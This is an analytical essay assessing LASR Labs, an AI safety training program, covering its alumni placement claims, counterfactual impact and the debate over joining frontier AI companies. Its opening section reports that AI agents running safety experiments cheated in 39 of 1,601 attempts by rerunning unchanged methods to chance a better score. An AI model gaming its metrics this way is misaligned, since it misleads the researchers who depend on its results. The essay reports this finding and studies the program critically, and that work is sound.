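Agents do better when they have a clear score to improve. In an August 2026 experiment that MINT Research describes, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small models. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten. On average, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cost only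 about $4 an hour.

The authors also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. A team that lets agents run its experiments has to check for such cheating before it trusts a result.

A LASR paper that improves a score on an existing benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of its authors' ability than it would have been in 2023. *A is for Absorption* shows an ability that is harder to hand over to an AI agent. Somebody had to notice that a latent with a respectable score did not activate on "short", suspect that this was more than noise and think of an experiment to find out. But a reader cannot tell from a finished paper whether a participant, the supervisor or an AI did this work, and LASR Labs now teaches its participants to automate their research. The surest way to find out is to ask the authors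 how they made their decisions.

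## How the program is meant to reduce risk, and the evidence

LASR Labs says it designed the program to help people move into full-time AI safety jobs, by giving them a published result and evidence that they can do research. Open Philanthropy described the same aim when it recommended its grant, which it counted toward growing the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. For the program to make AI safer in this way, five things should be true:

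1. AI safety teams need more capable researchers. (Inferred: LASR Labs says only that hiring managers want research taste.)
2. A supervised team project builds research ability and gives evidence of it. (Stated by LASR Labs.)
3. A published result helps participants get AI safety jobs. (Stated by LASR Labs.)
4. Many participants would otherwise have got such jobs later or not at all. (Inferred.)
5. The work they do in those jobs lowers the risk from advanced AI. (Inferred: LASR Labs states the goal of reducing existential risk, but not how its alumni's later work does so.)

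The papers could also reduce risk directly if developers or other researchers use the findings, even if every participant goes back to their old job.

### Whether safety teams lack junior researchers

Many people want to work in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years and that its admission rate fell nearly as low as Harvard's. LASR Labs also rejects most of its applicants. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, wrote that there was no lack of talented engineers who wanted to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But many applicants have never done safety research, so employers may still have too few people they would want to hire.

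AI safety is most clearly short of senior people. In the interview with Hardie, Gaspar said that too few experienced professionals were contributing to the field, which created a management bottleneck. Adding junior researchers can make this worse at first, because someone has to supervise them. A participant with ten years of engineering experience may be able to lead a team fairly soon, while a recent graduate probably needs several years.

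At least one employer, LawZero, says it needs people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit to try to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. However, he was writing to researchers at the leading AI companies, most of whom have far more experience than a typical LASR participant.

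AI is also changing what senior researchers need from junior ones. Agents can already do much of the engineering in a research project, though Kirgis and colleagues found that the results can still be poor. An experienced researcher who uses agents needs less help writing code and more help choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong. LASR Labs' emphasis on research taste and automated workflows fits this change. Agents could even increase demand for people, because they let a team start more projects and somebody has to check them all. But senior researchers can check them too, and it's too early to tell whether they will want more junior colleagues or fewer.

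There may also be little time. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years. If he is right, someone who finishes the next round in April 2027 and finds a job that autumn has perhaps a year to contribute before such agents exist. The program would then have to reduce risk mainly through what its alumni can do almost immediately, rather than through the research leaders some of them might become in the 2030s.

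### Feedback and research ability

The summer 2024 participants gave an average rating of 9.25 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the program, and its net promoter score was +75. A net promoter score is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. It can range from −100 to +100, so +75 is very high.

LASR Labs did not say how many of the roughly 20 cohort members responded. If all 20 replied, 15 could have given scores of 9 or 10 and the other five scores of 7 or 8. But four responses of 10, 10, 9 and 8 would produce the same two figures.

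Even a full set of replies would show that participants liked the program, not that they had become better researchers. One participant wrote that LASR had given them "a lot of confidence to do productive research", and another felt they had improved and now intended to work on AI safety full-time.

Supervisors are in a better position to judge. PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety, surveyed its mentors after its 2024 fellowship. Six of eight rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. LASR Labs gives no such ratings in its calls for applicants, but it does say there that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors. This is more convincing than the survey, because a supervisor who has watched someone work for 12 weeks has little reason to continue with a weak researcher.

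The accepted papers are also evidence of participants' ability, although a good supervisor deserves some of the credit. It is harder to show that participants gained that ability during the program, since they may have arrived with it. An employer might not mind, since it wants to know whether a candidate is good, but the distinction matters more to a funder paying for training.

### Where alumni work

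LASR Labs has reported on its alumni in several calls for applicants.

| Call | What LASR Labs reported |
|---|---|
| LASR Labs, April 2024 | From the 2023 cohort: three people at UK AISI, one on OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team, several others working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in PhDs |
| LASR Labs, October 2024 | Alumni at UK AISI, OpenAI, Leap Labs and def/acc |
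| LASR Labs, for summer 2026 | 90 percent had gone on to work in AI safety or security, including at UK AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving |
| LASR Labs, for winter 2027 | Also 90 percent, with Geodesic Research and the EU AI Act office added to the employers |

If 90 percent is right, the program is doing well by its own standard, but LASR Labs does not say how many alumni it counted or when. Judging by cohort sizes, the program had roughly 75 to 85 alumni by the end of 2025. If LASR Labs traced all of them, about 70 or 75 had worked in the field. If it heard back from only half, those who didn't reply may well have been less successful. The figure also stayed the same after the winter 2026 cohort finished, so LASR Labs may have reused it without counting again.

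It is also unclear what counts as work in AI safety or security. "Gone on to work" could include a three-month contract that ended long ago, or PhDs, which LASR Labs mentions in the next sentence without saying whether they are part of the 90 percent. The 2023 cohort had between 15 and 25 members, so the four people with named jobs in April 2024 were between 16 and 27 percent of it. Many others may have found jobs since then, but the share who had moved into AI safety by April 2024 depends heavily on whether PhDs and continued projects count.

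The paper also may not be what gets people hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. LASR participants spend three months around possible employers and leave with a supervisor who can recommend them, so they might get many of the same jobs without publishing anything. Conference acceptance probably matters even less for a first job, because it comes so late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, one of the named employers, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years outside frontier AI. An employer like that is more likely to read the preprint or ask the supervisor than to wait for a conference decision.

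### Who would have succeeded anyway

Suppose that 18 of the 20 participants in a round enter the field, and that 12 of the 18 would have done so without LASR Labs. The placement rate is 90 percent, but the program added six people to the field. If only four would have entered anyway, the program added 14, and the placement rate would still be 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

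LASR Labs has good reason to expect that some of its participants would have succeeded without the program. It picks a few people from hundreds of applicants by testing skills that employers want, and Hardie told Gaspar that participants were typically already motivated by AI safety. Many rejected applicants presumably go on to one of the similar programs LASR Labs recommends, and some participants would have done the same if they had been rejected.

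The program could still get those people into safety work sooner. If the 12 in the example each started a safety job six months earlier, that would add six years of work. It might also help them get better jobs or steer them toward more useful research. But if a participant takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains almost nothing, even though the participant's career has changed. The six additional people therefore add most when employers have money for posts they can't fill.

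The program is more likely to have a large counterfactual effect on participants who are new to AI safety, such as the chemists and physicists. In the same interview, Gaspar said that newcomers to Impact Research Groups, Arcadia's program for students, are more likely to lose interest, but that the program makes more difference if they stay. Hardie said organizers were still working out the best approach to this trade-off. A program that recruited more newcomers might have a lower placement rate than LASR Labs but still add more people to the field.

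PIBBSS has tried to describe this effect for its own fellows. It judged that Matthew Clarke's move from biomedical research had high counterfactual value, and that the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich might not otherwise have moved into research on how models develop. It also credited the fellowship directly with a postdoctoral offer to Agustin Martinez Suñé. These claims are plausible, partly because the fellows came from other fields. But PIBBSS made the judgments itself, without a comparison group, so the cases don't show how many fellows would have changed careers anyway.

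LASR Labs could get a better estimate by also tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 90 percent of participants and 60 percent of the near misses were working in AI safety two years later, the program probably helped. Because cohorts are small, LASR Labs would need to combine several rounds. The near misses would also be slightly weaker candidates. Some would have joined MATS or Pivotal instead, so the comparison would measure the value of LASR Labs over the next best option, which a funder choosing between programs needs to know.

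### Should safety researchers work at AI companies?

A safety job reduces risk only if the work does more good than harm, and people in the field disagree sharply about whether jobs at the companies building the most advanced models do. In October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave those companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He was also recruiting for LawZero, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

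Halberstadt argues against refusing or quitting such jobs, because if a safety-minded candidate turns down an alignment post, someone equally skilled who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. An employee can also influence decisions from the inside, and can attract much more attention by resigning over a serious problem than someone who never joined. Halberstadt recommends that new employees announce in advance what would make them leave.

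If this is right, an alignment employee's concern about the risk matters more than their technical skill, which the company could hire anyway. LASR Labs' tendency to attract people who already care would then be an advantage, though it also reduces the program's counterfactual effect on their careers.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case for staying. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but thinks it probably won't happen. His next best hope is that the leading companies take safety seriously, which is less likely if everyone who cares about it has quit. Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a world without a pause, but thinks public resignations clearly help to raise the alarm, and that reasonable calls to stop would probably help even if no pause came. Vitalik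 Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback amounts to the familiar argument that the good side must build dangerous technology first.

People disagree most about how much a safety employee can change. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own work as safe as possible. Such employees may do careful research, but they are unlikely to use the influence Halberstadt expects them to have.

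This dispute applies to only some LASR alumni. Of the eight employers and organizations LASR Labs has named in its calls, only OpenAI builds frontier models. UK AISI and the EU AI Act office are government bodies, Transformer describes Apollo Research as a nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving is the program's main funder. Benton made a similar choice, leaving Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, because competition pushes every company to underinvest in safety.

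But LASR Labs doesn't say how many participants went to each employer, and several of its supervisors work at Google DeepMind. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) reports hearing of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into an AI company, and believes that mentors from those companies are in especially high demand. These reports are secondhand, and Douglas doesn't name LASR Labs. Still, a program that trains people for technical safety work also makes them more attractive to AI companies and has little control over which jobs they take.

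### The value of the papers

Hardie told Gaspar that other safety papers had cited some of the work from summer 2024, and took this as a good sign that the work was useful. But Transformer describes AI safety as a small, close-knit field whose members often share funders, offices and friends, so a citation from within the field is weaker evidence of usefulness than use by someone outside it. Some researchers in natural language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods.

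David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that safety researchers outside academia often said one reason they didn't publish in the usual places was that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. LASR Labs partly addresses this problem, because every team has to learn to write such papers and many submit their work to reviewers outside the safety community.

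People also disagree about whether making current models safer reduces the long-term risk. In Halberstadt's summary, critics think today's methods probably won't work on superintelligent AI, and that they speed companies up by removing an obstacle to releasing models. Defenders think the methods will at least make it safe to use somewhat more advanced AI, which could then help with alignment research. Halberstadt thinks this debate should matter to independent researchers choosing a topic, and LASR teams face much the same choice in week 0.

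For example, McKenzie and colleagues built probes that take little compute to run. Adding these probes makes a release safer if the company would otherwise have released its model without a monitor, but brings the release forward if the company would have waited until it had one.
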